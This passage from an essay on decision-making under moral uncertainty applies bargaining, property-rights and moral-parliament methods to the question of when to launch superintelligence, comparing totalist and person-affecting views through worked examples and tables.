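Kaczmarek and colleagues use the credences to set what each representative owns at the start, rather than as exponents. In Jane's case, each owns half the savings. A launch date can't be divided like money, so for such choices they give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory. The winner decides, subject to any deals the representatives made beforehand.

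If the only options are to launch now or wait a year, no compromise is possible. With a 10% credence in totalism, the lottery gives a 10% chance of waiting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version gives the same lottery if the disagreement point combines the worst available result for each theory. Few people would want to settle the launch of superintelligence this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about a similar case, a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley. One of them finds it plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore also offer a version without chance, which selects the lottery's most likely outcome. With two dates and two theories, this version gives the same answer as My Favorite Theory.

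### If the representatives can't agree

The bargaining between two theories is imaginary, so nobody can observe what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for this disagreement point, including the worst result for each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing. They find none of them uniquely compelling.

The next table applies their formula to the choice between launching now and waiting a year. In the last row, a breakdown in talks leads to a 20-year stall with no progress on safety. Between the two thresholds, the solution is a lottery.

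| If there is no agreement | Launch now if credence in totalism is below | Wait a year if it is above | Advice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst option | 0% | 100% | 10% chance of waiting |
| A launch that kills everyone | 77.0% | 77.4% | Launch now |
| A fruitless 20-year stall | 0.53% | 5.4% | Wait a year |

A representative with more to lose from a breakdown has a weaker bargaining position. For totalism, extinction would be about 180 times as bad as giving up the one-year delay, while for the person-affecting view it would be only about 54 times as bad as accepting the delay. The totalist therefore gives way when a breakdown would mean extinction. When it would mean a stall, the person-affecting representative gives way, because each living person would lose 480 expected years while the far future would be unaffected.

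The 0.53% in the last row matches the break-even credence from common-ground scaling because measuring every gain from the stall restores the common scale. The stall harms only living people, so both theories count the same loss in life-years. Even so, the chance of waiting can't exceed about 21 times the credence in totalism, however many people could live in the future. At a 1% credence, the chance is at most about 21%.

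Doing nothing would mean never launching, so it is not a neutral disagreement point. In the running example, which leaves out other dangers, a totalist prefers never launching to any launch. The totalist representative would then have no reason to accept either date, and the bargain would have no solution.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) described a moral parliament, an idea he was developing with Ord, in which each theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. He presented it as a metaphor that was not exactly correct and left much undecided. If the person-affecting view is one caucus in this parliament, as Bostrom later suggested, that caucus would favor the launch dates he identifies as best for living people, and one's credence in the view determines how many seats it has.

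Newberry and Ord (2021) give more detailed rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small minority therefore has votes worth bargaining for. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so an option with very little support can't win by luck.

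Newberry and Ord illustrate the effect with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most probable, at 40%, counts only human welfare and recommends the pie. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. She gives the curry only a 30% chance of being permissible, but no delegate strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win.

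A parliament choosing among the three launch dates might have 100 delegates, 90 for the person-affecting view and 10 for totalism. Without a deal, the supposed lottery has a 10% chance of producing a 20-year delay, so living people would lose an expected 43 life-years each on average. With a certain one-year delay, they would lose only 23. The totalists would reject that, because they value their 10% chance of the long delay at 4.5 × 10¹³ life-years and the one-year delay at 3.5 × 10¹³. But if three or four totalists vote for 20 years and all the other delegates vote for one year, both groups expect to do better than without a deal. The one-year delay then wins with 96 or 97 votes.

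| Credence in totalism | Averaging with a life-year as common unit | My Favorite Theory | Moral parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 years | Now | Now |
| 10% | 20 years | Now | 1 year |
| 40% | 20 years | Now | 1 year |
| 60% | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |

If the delegates make every trade that benefits both groups, the one-year delay wins at credences from about 3% to 53%. Making the future billions of times larger hardly changes these figures, because it multiplies the value of the short and long delays by the same factor.

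The size of the future therefore doesn't swamp the interests of living people, but the totalists succeed only because of two odd features of the procedure. First, they can trade only because a 20-year delay is on the agenda. Without that option, the parliament votes 90 to 10 to launch now. Second, the person-affecting delegates compromise only because they falsely believe a lottery will decide the vote. If they knew that the largest vote would win, they could launch now without conceding anything. Newberry and Ord reply that imaginary delegates can be as ignorant as we like. That makes the procedure possible, but it doesn't explain why we should follow advice based on a false belief about the vote.

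### Giving way on other decisions

Totalist representatives can also trade across decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is equally confident in totalism and in a common-sense theory. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to preventing extinction or to local homeless people. The budget matters far more than the killing under totalism, and far less under the common-sense theory.

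When the representatives of Jenny's two theories bargain over both choices together, they agree to let the two die and fund the prevention of extinction. This outcome scores 9 on both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. The totalist representative concedes on killing in exchange for its preferred choice on extinction.

Suppose, similarly, that a government bargains over a one-year delay along with every other decision on which totalism and the person-affecting view disagree. Let S be everything at stake in these decisions for each living person, in life-years, and D the part that the delay accounts for. Assume that the delay is nearly all that matters to the totalist, who is willing to concede everything else for it. If G is the delay's value on totalism and w the chance of waiting, the Nash product is

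(S − wD)^(1 − c) × (wG)^c

when each theory's worst result is the disagreement point. This is largest when w = cS/D. The government should therefore wait for certain once the credence in totalism reaches D/S, the delay's share of what is at stake for living people. G has dropped out. The delay's importance relative to other decisions on the same theory affects the result, but its importance relative to the other theory's stake doesn't.

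At a 10% credence, the totalist wins the delay outright if the delay accounts for at most a tenth of that total. In the running example, each living person loses 23 years to the delay, so the other disputed decisions would have to be worth a combined 210 years or so per person. With a realistic death rate, each person loses about 2 years, and the other decisions would have to be worth about 18. Even that much would be hard to find, because the two theories agree on every choice that affects only living people. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor in a similar position, whose two theories disagree only about which charity to support, so neither theory's representative has anything to offer the other.

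A 20-year delay would provide enough to trade. Each living person would lose 426 years from it, compared with 23 from a one-year delay, which is only 5.5% as much. A totalist who credibly demands 20 years can therefore get a one-year delay at a credence of 5.5%.

### Plans that every theory expects to be worse

If Jenny bargains over her two choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. Both theories then give her plan an expected score of 0, although she could have chosen a plan that scores 9 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, because the advice depends on how much of her life she treats as one decision.

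My Favorite Theory seems to avoid this trouble as long as credences stay fixed, because the same theory then decides every choice. Gustafsson and Torpman count it as an advantage that the method prescribes consistent choices over time. But if credences change, the method is open to Gustafsson's later objection that methods without comparisons can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory.

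In this example, a government is evenly divided between the two theories. It expects a new argument to leave it 60% sure of one of them, and either is equally likely to be the one favoured. It will then choose between launching now and waiting a year, which would take 2 life-years from each living person. It will also decide whether to adopt a programme that would take 5 life-years from each living person and give future people 6 for every person now alive. The table shows the expected results in life-years per living person, compared with launching now and rejecting the programme.

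| Plan | Person-affecting view | Totalism |
|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever theory is then more probable | −3.5 | +2,187 |
| Wait a year and reject the programme in either case | −2 | +4,373 |

The second plan is better on both theories, but My Favorite Theory prescribes the first.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest a partial defence of methods with this problem. Whether a person ends up with the worse sequence depends on whether that person should look ahead and choose a whole plan, which MacAskill and colleagues regard as a separate question. Newberry and Ord say that a parliament would avoid the problem if it settled all of a person's decisions at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

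Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the options are the plans that a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, but not on the rest of her life. This is a reasonable answer for cases as simple as hers, but it doesn't cover later decisions that nobody can plan for yet. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

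Planning ahead also gives the larger stake more influence. Before the new argument arrives, both representatives in the government's case have reason to agree on the second plan. The government would then wait a year even if the argument left it 60% sure of the person-affecting view.
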